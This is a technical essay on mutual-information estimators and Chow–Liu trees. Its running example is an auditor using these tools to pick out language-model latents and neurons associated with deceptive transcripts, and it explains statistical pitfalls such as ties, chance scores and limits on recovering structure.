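Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger (2004), in *Estimating Mutual Information*, avoid bins by using distances between data points. To compare two neurons, plot each transcript as a point whose coordinates are their activations. For each point, find the distance d to its kth nearest neighbour, taking the distance between two points to be the larger of their horizontal and vertical gaps. Then count the points whose horizontal gap is less than d, n_x, and those whose vertical gap is less than d, n_y. The estimate is

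I ≈ ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n_x + 1) + ψ(n_y + 1)],

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. The result is in nats, each worth 1.44 bits.

If the neurons are independent, about n_x n_y / N points should lie within distance d both horizontally and vertically. This number is close to k, so the terms cancel. If the neurons are dependent, points that are close horizontally also tend to be close vertically, which makes n_x and n_y smaller for the same k and raises the estimate. Kraskov and colleagues recommend k between 2 and 4. For independent variables, their estimates averaged zero with every distribution they tried, although they could not prove that this always holds. Muvunza and colleagues used this estimator for the individual scores they compared with MINERVA.

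Ross adapted the method to a continuous variable and a label. For each transcript, find its kth nearest neighbour among the N_y transcripts with the same label, and then count how many transcripts of either label, m, are at least as close. The estimate is the average over all transcripts of

ψ(N) − ψ(N_y) + ψ(k) − ψ(m).

In the running example with k = 3, if the neuron is unrelated to deception, a deceptive transcript's third-nearest deceptive neighbour will typically be around the 300th nearest overall, and the terms roughly cancel. If that neighbour is only the sixth nearest overall, the transcript contributes 5.5 bits to the average. In Ross's tests, the nearest-neighbour method was far more accurate than binning, except when the bin size happened to be right. But nearest-neighbour estimates often have high variance, as Ince and colleagues point out, and that is a drawback when every true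 score is below 0.081 bits.

Skewed data can also make estimates inaccurate. Taking logarithms of a positive variable leaves its true mutual information unchanged but can greatly change the estimate. Kraskov and colleagues tested their method on a distribution with values packed tightly along the axes. It failed on the raw values but gave excellent results on their logarithms.

Repeated zeros are a worse problem. Suppose two latents each fire on 5% of 2,000 transcripts, independently, so their true mutual information is zero. Both are silent on about 1,805 transcripts. With k = 3, the third-nearest neighbour of each of these is at distance zero. No point is closer than that, so n_x and n_y are both zero and each of these transcripts contributes 14 bits. A version of the estimator that also counts points at distance zero gives about −9.5 bits for each instead.

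Kraskov and colleagues suggest breaking ties by adding noise of around 10⁻¹⁰. Gao, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Mutual Information for Discrete-Continuous Mixtures*, instead replace k with the number of tied points whenever d is zero, which brings the contribution in the example back to about zero. They prove that their estimate converges to the true value for most realistic mixtures of repeated and continuous values, and they list Chow–Liu tree learning as one of its uses. On data that were half continuous and half repeated points, adding noise helped somewhat, but only their estimator kept improving as the sample grew. However, in at least one of their tests, the noise was far larger than Kraskov and colleagues recommend. *Density estimation with atoms, and functional estimation for mixed discrete-continuous data* (2025) offers a more general solution, a wrapper that adapts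 any estimator for continuous data to data with repeated values.

### Correlation and the Gaussian copula

If two variables are jointly Gaussian, their correlation ρ determines their mutual information:

I = −½ log₂(1 − ρ²).

If two variables are jointly Gaussian, a correlation of 0.1 corresponds to 0.007 bits of mutual information, 0.5 to 0.21 bits and 0.9 to 1.2 bits. Converting correlations this way takes the least computation of any method for scoring billions of pairs, but the estimates can be badly wrong when the variables are not Gaussian.

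The Gaussian formula for mutual information depends only on correlation, so it can miss a dependence completely. Let U be −1, 0 or 1 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, and let V be the absolute value of U. Their correlation is zero because positive and negative values of U cancel, so the formula gives zero. But U determines V, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so their mutual information is one bit.

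The formula can also overestimate mutual information. Suppose two neurons are independent with variance 1 on 1,999 transcripts, and both reach 50 on the remaining one. That single transcript raises their correlation to 0.56, so the formula gives 0.27 bits, but the actual mutual information is about 0.006 bits.

Ince and colleagues reduce this second problem with a Gaussian copula, which uses only the order of the values:

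1. Rank the N activations of each unit and divide the ranks by N + 1.
2. Replace each result with the value at that quantile of a standard Gaussian.
3. Calculate the correlation of the new values and apply the formula.

An activation of 50 now counts only as the highest rank, so the false dependence almost disappears. The estimate of mutual information with a label is −½ Σ p(y) log₂ σ_y², where σ_y² is the variance of the new values among transcripts with label y. For the neuron that detects deception perfectly, this estimate would be 0.064 bits. Ten equal bins would give 0.034 bits, and the true value is 0.081.

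Ince and colleagues show that, apart from sampling error, the copula estimate is a lower bound on the true mutual information. A wrong assumption about the shape of the dependence can therefore make the estimate too low, but not too high. The copula estimate is still zero for U and V.

This guarantee requires continuous data and can fail when values are tied. Suppose a program breaks ties by file order and the file lists the deceptive transcripts last. A latent that never fires would then get its 20 highest ranks on the deceptive transcripts, and so would score the same 0.064 bits as a perfect detector. Any two latents that rarely fire would get almost the same ranks and appear strongly dependent, which would ruin a Chow–Liu tree. Breaking ties at random, separately for each latent, avoids both problems but adds noise.

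### Scores that arise by chance

Even a good estimator gives some unrelated units positive scores. Ince and colleagues note that when a binned unit is independent of the label, 2N ln(2) · I approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with (r − 1)(s − 1) degrees of freedom, where N is the number of samples, I is the estimated mutual information in bits, and r and s are the numbers of bins and label values. An on/off latent and a yes-or-no label give one degree of freedom, so the distribution has a mean of 1. With 2,000 samples, the average chance score is therefore about 1/(2 × 2,000 × 0.693) = 0.00036 bits.

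An auditor who keeps the best of 65,536 latents needs to know how high the largest chance score is likely to be. The largest of that many independent chi-squared values is about 18.7, which corresponds to 0.0067 bits, or 8% of the label's entropy. Latents A and B from the earlier examples both score higher, at 0.031 and 0.014 bits.

Measured in bits, this chance level doesn't depend on how common the behaviour is. If half the transcripts were deceptive, it would still be 0.0067 bits, but that would be only 0.7% of the maximum. The chance level does rise with the number of comparisons. For the 2.1 billion pairs of latents that a Chow–Liu tree compares, the same calculation gives 0.014 bits, so the strongest accidental link between two latents would be about as strong as the real link between B and deception.

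A common rule of thumb is that the chi-squared approximation needs an expected count of at least five transcripts in each cell of the table. With only 20 deceptive transcripts, few latents meet this. Even A, which fires on 80 transcripts, would fire on only 0.8 deceptive ones on average by chance. Counting the ways to distribute the 20 deceptive labels among the 2,000 transcripts gives exact probabilities.

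| Transcripts on which the latent fires | Deceptive ones among them | Score (bits) | Chance of a score this high, chi-squared | Chance of a score this high, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.0033 | 1 in 430 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.0067 | 1 in 63,000 | 1 in 10,500 |
| 80 | 7 | 0.0075 | 1 in 190,000 | 1 in 156,000 |

The chi-squared approximation is decent for the latent that fires 80 times but poor for the rare ones. If every latent in the dictionary fired on exactly two transcripts, about six would reach 0.0067 bits by luck, while the approximation gives one. It also overestimates the average for rare latents. Unrelated latents that fire on a single transcript average 0.00004 bits, a ninth of the chi-squared figure, because 99% of them fire on a transcript that isn't deceptive.

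### Permutation tests

A permutation test estimates how high the scores can get by chance. The auditor shuffles the labels among the transcripts, which breaks any connection between latents and deception, then recalculates all 65,536 scores and records only the largest. After 1,000 shuffles, the auditor sets the threshold at the value that 5% of these maximums exceed. If no latent is related to deception, there is about a 5% chance that any of them will score above this threshold.

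Shuffling requires no formula for the chance distribution. Each shuffle keeps the number of deceptive transcripts and the dependences among the latents, so a hundred copies of one latent don't count as a hundred separate chances of a high score. The estimator's upward bias affects the shuffled scores too. Knauer and colleagues used this kind of correction in ConceptTracer.

If a screen uses a single threshold for all units and includes neurons with ten bins, those neurons' higher chance scores will raise the threshold for on/off latents as well. The auditor can instead convert each score to a probability under that unit's own chance distribution. For on/off latents, this is the exact calculation above.

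Permutation tests can also help when adding units to a set. *Resampling methods for parameter-free and robust feature selection with mutual information* (2007) tests whether a new variable adds more information than a shuffled version of itself. In its synthetic example, the estimated mutual information fell after the third relevant variable was added, which might have ended the search too early, but the test still identified the variable as relevant.

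The shuffled items must be interchangeable when there is no real effect, and tokens from the same transcript are not. Suppose an auditor skips pooling and treats 2,000 transcripts of 500 tokens each as a million samples. A latent for some unusual topic fires on every token of one transcript, which happens to be deceptive. Its score is 0.0033 bits, as in the first row of the table, but with a million samples the chi-squared statistic is about 4,600, which looks like overwhelming evidence. The probability of this result arising by chance is still 1 in 100, because only one transcript had to be deceptive. Nearest-neighbour estimators also assume independent samples, but a token's nearest neighbours may be other tokens from the same transcript.

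The remedy is to shuffle labels between whole transcripts. For brain recordings, where neighbouring moments resemble one another, Ince and colleagues similarly suggest shuffling in blocks or shifting the whole series in time. When a dataset contains matched pairs of deceptive and honest responses, as in the LessWrong post on concealment, the auditor should swap labels only within pairs.

A permutation test shows that a dependence is unlikely to be due to chance but doesn't explain it. The negotiation latent from the earlier example could still easily pass the test. Shuffling labels only among transcripts of the same type would prevent this, provided the auditor has recorded the type.

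### Certifying large values

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove a limit that applies to every estimator. They consider any procedure that calculates a lower bound on mutual information from N samples and is right at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution. When N is at least 50, there is at least a 96% chance that the bound it gives will be no higher than

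2 ln N + 5 nats.

For 2,000 transcripts, this is 20.2 nats, or 29 bits.

The proof relies on not being able to tell from a sample how many values it has missed. If all N = 2,000 observations are different, they might come from a distribution with unlimited possible values, or from one with a small multiple of N² values, which would also rarely produce a repeat in N draws. We can't tell which from the sample, so a safe lower bound on entropy can't exceed the entropy of the smaller distribution, which is at most about 2 ln N plus a constant. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either variable, so the same limit applies to lower bounds on it.

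Scores against a rare label are not affected, because they can't exceed 0.081 bits. The same is true of MINERVA's scores when the target is a yes-or-no label. MINERVA uses a neural estimator called MINE, whose inventors claimed that the number of samples it needs grows only polynomially. McAllester and Stratos found an error in the proof of that claim.

Mutual information between continuous neurons has no such ceiling, and it is infinite for exact copies. But Kraskov's estimator, with k = 3 and 2,000 transcripts, gives exact copies a score of 9.6 bits. Neurons that are slightly less alike can get nearly the same score, so the order in which a Chow–Liu tree links near-copies may be partly arbitrary.

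For most pairs of neurons, 29 bits is ample, since a correlation of 0.999 corresponds to only 4.5 bits under the Gaussian formula. The limit matters more when comparing whole layers, which could share hundreds of bits. For these, McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating two entropies separately and subtracting one from the other. This can produce realistic large values, but the result isn't guaranteed to be an upper or a lower bound.

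## The Chow–Liu tree and the two claims made for it

Mutual-information ranking compares each unit only with the behaviour label. A Chow–Liu tree also accounts for how the units depend on one another. It treats the label as another variable and joins all n variables with n − 1 links, so exactly one path runs between any two of them.

Researchers make two claims for this tree. The approximation claim is that no other tree-shaped distribution is closer to the true one, and it holds for every discrete distribution whose pairwise distributions are known. The recovery claim is that the links are real, meaning that once a variable's neighbours in the tree are known, no other variable adds information about it. This claim requires much stronger assumptions, and researchers rely on it when they read a link as a direct relationship between two units.

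### From divergence to edge weights

Chow and Liu, in *Approximating Discrete Probability Distributions with Dependence Trees* (1968), were looking for a way to store a probability distribution in limited computer memory. A full table for 96 yes-or-no variables has about 8 × 10²⁸ entries. They therefore let each variable depend on at most one other. Pick any variable as the root, and let pa(i) be the next variable on the path from i to the root. The tree distribution is

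P_T(x) = P(x_root) × ∏ P(x_i | x_pa(i)),

with one factor for every variable except the root. Each factor involves only two variables, so tables of pairs are enough to calculate it. For any given tree, the closest distribution to the true one uses the true conditional probabilities, since any others add a further positive term to the divergence. That leaves the choice of tree.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence from P to P_T is the average of log P(x) − log P_T(x) under the true distribution. The average of log P(x) is −H(X), where H(X) is the entropy of all the variables together. Writing E for an average under P, this gives

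D(P ‖ P_T) = −H(X) − E[log P(x_root)] − Σ E[log P(x_i | x_pa(i))].

Each conditional probability splits into a part about x_i alone and a part about the pair:

log P(x_i | x_pa(i)) = log P(x_i) + log [P(x_i, x_pa(i)) / (P(x_i) P(x_pa(i)))].

The average of log P(x_i) is −H(X_i), and the average of the other part is the mutual information between X_i and its parent. Substituting both gives

D(P ‖ P_T) = [Σ H(X_i) − H(X)] − Σ I(X_i; X_pa(i)).

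The bracketed term is the same for every tree. It is the divergence we would get if we treated all the variables as independent. Each link reduces that divergence by the link's mutual information, so the closest tree is the one with the largest total mutual information across its links.

Mutual information is symmetric, so the choice of root does not affect the result. The tree's links therefore have no direction and do not show which variable influences which.

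### Building the tree

There are n^(n−2) possible trees on n variables, or 100 million for just ten, so checking them all is not an option. Chow and Liu used an algorithm that Joseph Kruskal had developed for a similar problem:

1. Calculate the mutual information of every pair of variables.
2. Sort the pairs from highest to lowest.
3. Go down the list, adding each link unless a path already joins its two ends.
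4. Stop after n − 1 links.

Taking the strongest available link at each step produces a tree with the largest possible total, though in other problems this approach usually doesn't guarantee the best combination. Suppose a tree omits the strongest link. Adding that link creates a loop, and removing any other link from the loop leaves a tree with at least as large a total. The same argument applies at every later step.

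The algorithm uses only the order of the scores, so an estimation error that raises all of them equally doesn't change the tree, but a small error that reverses the order of two pairs can.

Chow and Liu demonstrated the method on four yes-or-no variables, measuring information in nats.

| Pair | Mutual information (nats) | What the algorithm does |
|---|---|---|
| x₂ and x₃ | 0.189 | Adds the link |
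| x₁ and x₂ | 0.079 | Adds the link |
| x₄ and any of the others | 0.0051 each | Adds one of the three |
| x₁ and x₃ | 0.00005 | Stops before reaching it |

If x₁ and x₃ had shared 0.05 nats instead, their link would have come up third, and the algorithm would have rejected it because a path already joined them through x₂. The three-way tie means that three different trees are equally good. Each has a divergence of 0.094 from the true distribution, compared with 0.364 for a model in which all four variables are independent. (By the formula, the two figures should differ by 0.273, the total of the links. They differ by 0.270, presumably because of rounding.)

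This example shows how the two claims differ. All three trees link both x₁ and x₃ to x₂, which implies that x₁ and x₃ depend on each other. Calculated from the example's probabilities, this implied dependence is 0.028 nats, more than 500 times the true value. In fact, x₁ and x₃ are almost independent, though both relate to x₂, as we would see if they were separate causes of x₂. No tree can represent that pattern, so the best tree approximates the distribution closely but gets its structure wrong.

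### Recognising handwritten numerals

Chow and Liu also tested the method on about 19,000 numerals that four inventory clerks at a department store had written on the job. A scanner turned each numeral into 96 yes-or-no measurements. Chow and Liu built ten trees from 6,947 of the numerals, one for each digit, and then assigned each of the remaining 12,000 to the digit whose distribution made its measurements most probable.

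| How the measurements depend on one another | Numerals misread |
|---|---|
| All independent | 0.901% |
| Arbitrary chain, each depending on the one before | 0.829% |
| Best tree | 0.417% |

The chain has as many links as the best tree but removed only a small part of the error, so the gain came mainly from choosing the right links. The best tree misclassified about 50 numerals and the independent model about 108.

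This is good evidence that the approximation is useful, but the experiment didn't check whether the links were real. It also used trees differently from a screen for deception, because it built a separate tree for each digit instead of including the digit as a variable. An auditor could similarly build one tree from deceptive transcripts and another from honest ones, then compare the probabilities they give a new transcript. With only 20 deceptive transcripts, though, the tree for deception would be very unreliable.

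### How good the best tree is

Some applications need only the approximation claim. *PINE* (2026) simplifies models made of many decision trees. To judge whether an input is plausible, it bins the input variables, fits a Chow–Liu tree and uses −log P_T(x) as the score. The tree's links don't have to be real for this, as long as the tree gives unusual inputs a low probability.

The guarantee requires the weights to be mutual information. *Chow-Liu Ordering for Long-Context Reasoning in Chain-of-Agents* (2026) uses a tree to decide the order in which language-model agents read the chunks of a long document. Its weights are similarities between embeddings, which are vectors representing the chunks' content. The algorithm still finds the tree with the largest total similarity, but the derivation above no longer shows that this tree is closest to any distribution.

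Even with the right weights, the best tree can miss all the information an auditor needs. In the earlier example, P and Q carry information about deception only when read together. They have 0.919 bits of mutual information with each other and none individually with the label. The tree therefore links P to Q and attaches the label to one of them by a link of weight zero. The total dependence among the three variables, which is the bracket in the formula, is 1 bit. The tree captures 92% of it, and the missing 0.081 bits are the information P and Q jointly carry about deception.

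The imbalance would be worse in a full dictionary, where the mutual information between two latents can be twelve times that between any latent and the label. A tree over 65,536 latents could be an excellent approximation overall and still place the label badly.

An auditor also can't easily find out how good the approximation is. The formula can be used to tell which of two trees is closer, because the bracket cancels, but the actual distance depends on H(X), the joint entropy of all the variables. Estimating that for thousands of units would take far more data than anyone has. A practical alternative is to check whether the tree correctly predicts some property of the data that wasn't used to build it.

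### When the links are the real ones

The recovery claim starts from the assumption that the true distribution is itself a tree. Suppose that U and W are related only through V, so that the true tree is U–V–W. Bhattacharyya, Price and colleagues (2021), in *Near-Optimal Learning of Tree-Structured Distributions by Chow-Liu*, use an identity that holds for any three variables:

I(V; W) − I(U; W) = I(V; W | U) − I(U; W | V).

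In this tree, U adds no information about W once V is known, so the last term is zero and the right-hand side can't be negative. The real link V–W is therefore at least as strong as the indirect connection between U and W. By the same reasoning, dependence never increases along a longer path, so an algorithm that favors strong links will favor the real ones.

This argument fails if the true distribution contains a loop, because the algorithm then has to drop at least one real link. The argument also fails if an important variable is missing from the data. Suppose three latents each respond to the same topic and are otherwise unrelated. If the topic isn't one of the variables, all three pairs of latents are dependent, and the tree keeps the two strongest links. This wrongly implies that two of the latents are unrelated once the third is known. Noisy measurements can cause similar errors even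 when no variable is missing. Other methods add hidden variables or allow loops.

The weights don't all have to be different, although textbook accounts usually add this condition. *A Large-Deviation Analysis of the Maximum-Likelihood Learning of Markov Tree Structures* (Tan, Anandkumar and colleagues, 2009) shows that a pair without a real link only needs to score lower than every link on the path between its two ends. Two real links can have equal weights, because the algorithm will add both.

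They also prove that this condition holds automatically if the true tree is connected and every combination of values has a nonzero probability. Exact duplicates break the second requirement. If latent A and its copy always fire together, the combination "A fires and the copy doesn't" never occurs, and the label has equally strong links to both. The algorithm picks one of the two links arbitrarily.

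Requiring the tree to be connected is also a serious restriction. Most latents in a large dictionary may have nothing to do with deception, and many may be unrelated to one another. The correct graph would then be a forest of separate trees. The Chow–Liu algorithm always returns n − 1 links, so it joins these trees with links that reflect only chance. Tan, Anandkumar and Willsky (2010), in *Learning High-Dimensional Markov Forest Distributions*, point out that the algorithm is guaranteed to fail when the true graph is disconnected, however much data there is.

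They solve this by building the usual tree and then removing every link below a threshold, which becomes lower as the sample grows. They prove that this recovers the true forest with enough data. It works even when the number of variables grows almost exponentially with the number of samples, provided the weakest real link stays above some fixed level. One problem they had in mind was a study of childhood asthma with about a million variables, most of them genetic, and about a thousand children. The method has the most difficulty when the variables are completely independent and the least when the true structure is a connected tree.

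The threshold is hard to set for a rare behaviour. In the running example, the strongest accidental link between two latents would be about as strong as latent B's real link to deception, so a threshold high enough to exclude the accidental link might also remove the real one. A lower threshold for links to the label might solve this, since there are far fewer of these links and the strongest accidental one would be only about half as strong.

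### How many transcripts recovery needs

In 1973, Chow and Wagner proved that the algorithm is consistent. If independent samples come from a distribution with a unique tree, the probability of finding the wrong tree approaches zero as the sample grows. If the true distribution isn't a tree, the algorithm can at best find a closest tree, however much data it has.

The errors disappear at a rate that depends on how close the competing weights are. Tan and colleagues showed in a 2009 paper that, for a connected tree, the probability of an error eventually falls like e^(−NK), where N is the number of samples and K is a constant that depends on the distribution. The most likely mistake is a single swap, in which the algorithm links two variables that are related only indirectly and omits one of the real links on the path between them.

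To find K, we look at every such swap and take the one that is easiest to make by accident. When the two pairs have similar distributions, its rate is approximately

(I_real − I_false)² / (2 Var(s_real − s_false)),

where s is log [P(x_i, x_j) / (P(x_i) P(x_j))], the quantity whose average is the mutual information. Tan and colleagues interpret this as a signal-to-noise ratio. The signal is the gap between the two weights, and the noise is how much that gap varies from sample to sample.

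The gap is very small when one latent is nearly a copy of another. Suppose that latent A′ fires on each of A's transcripts with 95% probability and never fires otherwise. The true tree is A′–A–label, because A′ is related to deception only through A. The true mutual information with the label is 0.031 bits for A and 0.029 bits for A′. In the running example, A fires on 16 deceptive transcripts, and there is a 44% chance (0.95¹⁶) that A′ fires on all 16 too. If it does, any of A's transcripts that it misses are honest, so A′ looks at least as good a detector as A, and the tree will usually attach the label to A′ instead. Reducing that 44% chance to below 1% would take more than 10,000 transcripts at the same rates.

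Weak links need even more data. Tan and colleagues simulated a star with one central variable and three others, each of which had a 51% or 49% chance of being zero depending on the centre's value. They needed about 8 million samples just to estimate the error rate accurately. In a companion paper on Gaussian variables, they found that, for given correlations along the links, a star is the hardest shape to learn and a chain is the easiest. This is a problem for screening because a behaviour that many otherwise unrelated units reflect would be the centre of a star.

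Bhattacharyya and colleagues set an easier goal than finding exactly the right tree. They ask how many samples the algorithm needs to find a tree whose divergence is within ε of the smallest possible. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the answer for n yes-or-no variables is

- about n²/ε² samples for an arbitrary distribution, and
- about n/ε samples if the true distribution is a tree.

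They also prove that neither figure can be improved much for this algorithm.

The difference comes from how the estimation errors combine. Suppose the pairs V–W and U–W have almost equal weights. In an arbitrary distribution, the errors in the two estimates can be largely unrelated, so the algorithm needs an accurate estimate of each weight. But if the true tree is U–V–W, and U and V are yes-or-no variables, the weights can be this close only if one of U and V almost determines the other. A sample that overstates one weight will then overstate the other by about the same amount, so it gives a more accurate estimate of the difference between the weights than of either weight.

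For n = 65,536 and a total error of 100 bits, or about 0.0015 bits per link, these formulas give roughly 650 samples if the true distribution is a tree and 430,000 if it isn't. A set of 2,000 transcripts could therefore be enough in the first case and too small in the second, and nobody has checked which case applies.

The guarantee covers the tree as a whole, and the label is a tiny part of it, so even a much smaller total error could leave the label in the wrong place. Attaching the label to an unrelated latent instead of A adds only 0.031 bits of error. To rule this out, ε would have to be below 0.031, which requires about 2 million transcripts if the true distribution is a tree and more than 4 trillion otherwise. These are worst-case figures, and a strong link to the label may be obvious with far fewer transcripts.

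### The cost of comparing every pair

With 65,536 latents and 2,000 transcripts, counting how often each of the 2.1 billion pairs fires together takes about 4 trillion steps. That was out of reach in 1968, but a modern graphics processor can do it in seconds as one large matrix multiplication. The resulting scores take up about 8.6 gigabytes at four bytes each. Adding the label as another variable barely changes these figures.

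Neurons take more computation because their activations vary continuously. A nearest-neighbour estimator has to process each pair separately. At a millisecond per pair on one processor core, 65,536 neurons would take 25 days, and the 348,160 neurons of Gemma 3 4B would take nearly two years. Binning the activations or using the Gaussian copula is much faster but reintroduces the errors described earlier.

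The algorithm can skip most of its computation when most variables are zero in most samples. *An accelerated Chow and Liu algorithm* (Meilă, 1999) uses two shortcuts to do this for data such as words in documents, where each document contains only a small part of the vocabulary.

One way to reduce the computation is to store each sample as a list of the variables that are on, and count only pairs that appear in the same list. With N samples and at most s variables on in each, there are at most s²N/2 such occurrences to count. Checking every pair of n variables in every sample takes about n²N/2 steps.

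The other shortcut deals with pairs that are never on together. For these, mutual information depends only on how often each variable is on. For any given variable, the score rises with the partner's frequency, so sorting the variables by frequency ranks these pairs without calculating their scores. The algorithm calculates a pair's score only when that pair might be the next link to add. The main counting and sorting step takes time proportional to about s²N log(s²N/n). In Meilă's experiments, the new version was up to a thousand times faster.

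Latents look ideal for this when each token is treated separately, since only 32,640 pairs are active together on each token in Morise's autoencoder. Pooling over whole responses removes most of this advantage. If a latent counts as "on" whenever it fires anywhere in a long response, most latents could be on, and almost every pair would occur together in some response. A stricter threshold would make the data sparse again but would also change what the tree describes.

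### A test on mouse neurons

The mouse studies mentioned earlier come closest to a large-scale test on real neurons. In *Exact minimax entropy models of large-scale neuronal activity*, Lynn and colleagues used recordings of 1,485 cells in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, as a mouse ran through a virtual environment. The cells carried a protein whose fluorescence changes with electrical activity, and a microscope imaged them 30 times a second for 39 minutes. This gave about 70,000 frames, with each cell marked active or silent in every frame.

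Only 9% of the 1.1 million pairs had significant mutual information, and the average over all pairs was 0.00029 bits. The best tree concentrates on the few pairs that had far more, and its links total 26.2 bits, about 0.018 bits each. A tree that joined the cells using the shortest total physical distance captured less than half as much.

The tree reduces uncertainty about the whole population by 26.2 bits, or 14.4% of the independent entropy (the sum of the cells' separate entropies). Lynn and colleagues compare this to fixing the states of 214 randomly chosen cells. The share of the dependence among the cells that the tree captures is a different figure. It could be much higher, but calculating it would require the joint entropy of all 1,485 cells.

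They therefore tested the tree on the number of cells active at the same moment, which it had not been built to match. If the cells were independent, 50 or more would almost never be active in the same frame. In the recordings this happened at least 100 times as often as independence would predict, and the tree correctly predicted most of the increase. A random tree did hardly better than assuming independence. So a tree with about one link per cell can reproduce a property of the whole population.

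The tree was less accurate about individual pairs, reproducing strong correlations well but underestimating weak and negative ones. Most pairs of cells were negatively correlated, yet almost every link in the tree was positive, because the pairs with the most mutual information were nearly all positive. *Exactly solvable statistical physics models for large neuronal populations* acknowledges that competing interactions missing from the tree shape the detailed patterns of activity. These results support the approximation claim but count against reading the tree as a map of the real interactions.

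The data also fall short of what the recovery claim requires. Successive frames are not independent, so Lynn and colleagues estimated their error bars by resampling whole minutes of the recording. The microscope recorded only some of the cells in the hippocampus. One cell in the tree had 29 links, far more than any cell in a random tree or in the tree based on distance. The tree alone can't show whether this cell coordinates the others or is just the recorded cell that best tracks some shared input from outside the recording.

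The preference for positive links would probably carry over to autoencoder latents, because it comes partly from how rarely the units are active. Suppose two latents each fire on 5% of transcripts. Their mutual information is 0.286 bits if they always fire together but only 0.004 bits if they never do, since independent latents would fire together on only 0.25% of transcripts. A latent that shuts off whenever the model begins to deceive could therefore be part of the behaviour but have a link too weak for the tree to keep.

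## Reading a set of relevant units off the tree

To select units with a Chow–Liu tree, a researcher includes the behaviour label as one of the variables and keeps the units directly linked to it. The researcher doesn't have to decide how many to keep, and if the data follow a tree, the other units give no further information about the label once the kept units are known. But when the behaviour is rare, the set can shrink to a single unit, the one with the highest mutual information with the label.

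### Why the neighbours are enough in a true tree

A Markov blanket of the label is a set of units S that makes all the others uninformative about it:

I(X_rest; Y | X_S) = 0.

This is the quantity that selection should minimise according to Brown and colleagues, so the smallest Markov blanket is the ideal shortlist.

If the true distribution is a tree, the label's neighbours form a Markov blanket. Taking the label away would split the tree into branches, each containing one neighbour. Let n_b be the activation of the neighbour in branch b, and r_b the activations of the other units in that branch. With the label as the root, the distribution is

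P(y, x) = P(y) × ∏ P(n_b | y) P(r_b | n_b).

The factors P(r_b | n_b) are the same for both values of the label, so they cancel when we calculate its probability given all the units:

P(y | x) ∝ P(y) × ∏ P(n_b | y).

Only the neighbours remain.

The spanning tree finds these neighbours because, by the data processing inequality, dependence never increases along a path. If a unit X is related to the label only through another unit Z, then X shares no more information with the label than Z does, and no more than X shares with Z. The name comes from the case where X is computed from Z, since processing a signal can't add information about its source.

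In *The Recovery of Causal Poly-Trees from Statistical Data*, first presented in 1987, Rebane and Pearl (2013) extend this result to polytrees, which are loop-free causal networks where a variable can have several independent direct causes, called its parents. They prove that the spanning tree still finds every link, apart from cases with ties. But a variable's neighbours may no longer be enough, because its Markov blanket in a causal network contains its children's other parents as well as its parents and children (Friedman, Geiger and Goldszmidt, 1997, *Bayesian Network Classifiers*).

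For example, suppose latent T fires on negotiations, which make up 100 of the 2,000 transcripts and are deceptive at the same rate as the rest. Latent L fires on any transcript that is a negotiation or deceptive, 119 in all. T alone has zero mutual information with the label, and L alone has 0.042 bits. Together they have 0.077 bits, because a transcript on which L fires without T must be deceptive. The tree correctly links the label to L and L to T, but a researcher who keeps only L, the label's neighbour, loses almost half the information.

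Rebane and Pearl test for this pattern by looking for two variables that are independent of each other but linked to the same third variable. T and the label pass the test, which identifies both as parents of L. With only 20 deceptive transcripts, though, it is hard to tell independence from a weak relationship. An auditor could instead check directly whether each of L's neighbours adds information about deception once L is known.

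### Which units the tree keeps

The Chow–Liu algorithm adds the strongest links first and skips any link that would close a loop. Ignoring ties, a unit is therefore a neighbour of the label unless the two are joined by a chain of links that are each stronger than their direct link.

The highest-scoring unit is always a neighbour of the label. Any other path between them must end with another unit's link to the label, and none of those links is stronger than the top unit's own. The tree therefore always keeps the top-ranked unit, even when it is a negotiation latent whose score comes from how someone collected the data.

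The tree drops a unit X if a chain of links connects it to the label and every link in the chain is stronger than X's direct link to the label. In the simplest case, a higher-scoring unit Z shares more information with X than the label does. This comparison counts all the information X and Z share, whether or not it concerns the behaviour.

This rule works well for exact duplicates. In the earlier example, latent A and its nine copies filled the top of the ranking and pushed out latent B, which fires on the four deceptive transcripts that A misses. Each copy shares 0.242 bits with A and only 0.031 with the label, so the tree keeps one of the ten. B shares about 0.0001 bits with A and 0.014 with the label, so it stays too, provided no other latents form a chain between them.

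The tree can drop a unit because of a longer chain, which is a weakness. Suppose B has a link of 0.016 bits to a latent E, E is strongly linked to F, and F is strongly linked to A. The tree would drop B even if E and F had nothing to do with deception.

ARACNE, a method that Margolin and colleagues published in 2006 for reconstructing gene networks, uses a more cautious rule. It calculates the mutual information between every pair of genes and discards links that could be due to chance. Then, in every group of three genes that are all linked to one another, it removes the weakest link, on the assumption that this link reflects an indirect relationship. A researcher can set a margin so that nearly equal links are kept. ARACNE would keep B, because no single latent has strong links to both B and the label. Apart from links that the chance threshold discards, ARACNE keeps every link in the Chow–Liu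 tree, because it removes a link only when a chain of two stronger links joins the same pair, and no chain of stronger links joins a pair linked in the tree.

### Why a rare label tends to become a leaf

A leaf is a variable with only one neighbour. The label is especially likely to become a leaf when the behaviour is rare, because the label's entropy then limits each of its links to 0.081 bits, while links between latents can be much stronger.

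If two latents, C and D, each fire on 5% of transcripts and fire together on 4%, they share 0.170 bits, more than twice the most that the label can share with any latent. At most one of them can therefore be a neighbour of the label, however informative each is about deception.

If deception is equally likely on C's transcripts whether or not D also fires, and D gives no information about deception when C doesn't fire, then D is redundant and can be dropped from the tree. But suppose the 80 transcripts on which both fire are honest negotiations. C alone fires on 20 product descriptions, 11 of them deceptive, and D alone fires on 20 messages about deadlines, 9 of them deceptive.

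| | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|
| C and the label | 0.015 |
| D and the label | 0.010 |
| C and D together, with the label | 0.061 |
| C and D with each other | 0.170 |

D adds 0.046 bits to what C provides, more than four times its individual score, because knowing both latents lets us exclude the negotiations. A ranking would probably include both, but the tree drops D, and so does ARACNE unless the margin is large.

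In a large dictionary, this can happen to almost every unit. The best latent in the running example, A, shares 0.031 bits with the label. Two latents that each fire on 100 transcripts share that much with each other if they have 33 of those transcripts in common. The algorithm adds all the links above 0.031 bits before it adds any link to the label. If those links have already joined most of the latents into one cluster, the label can attach to that cluster only once.

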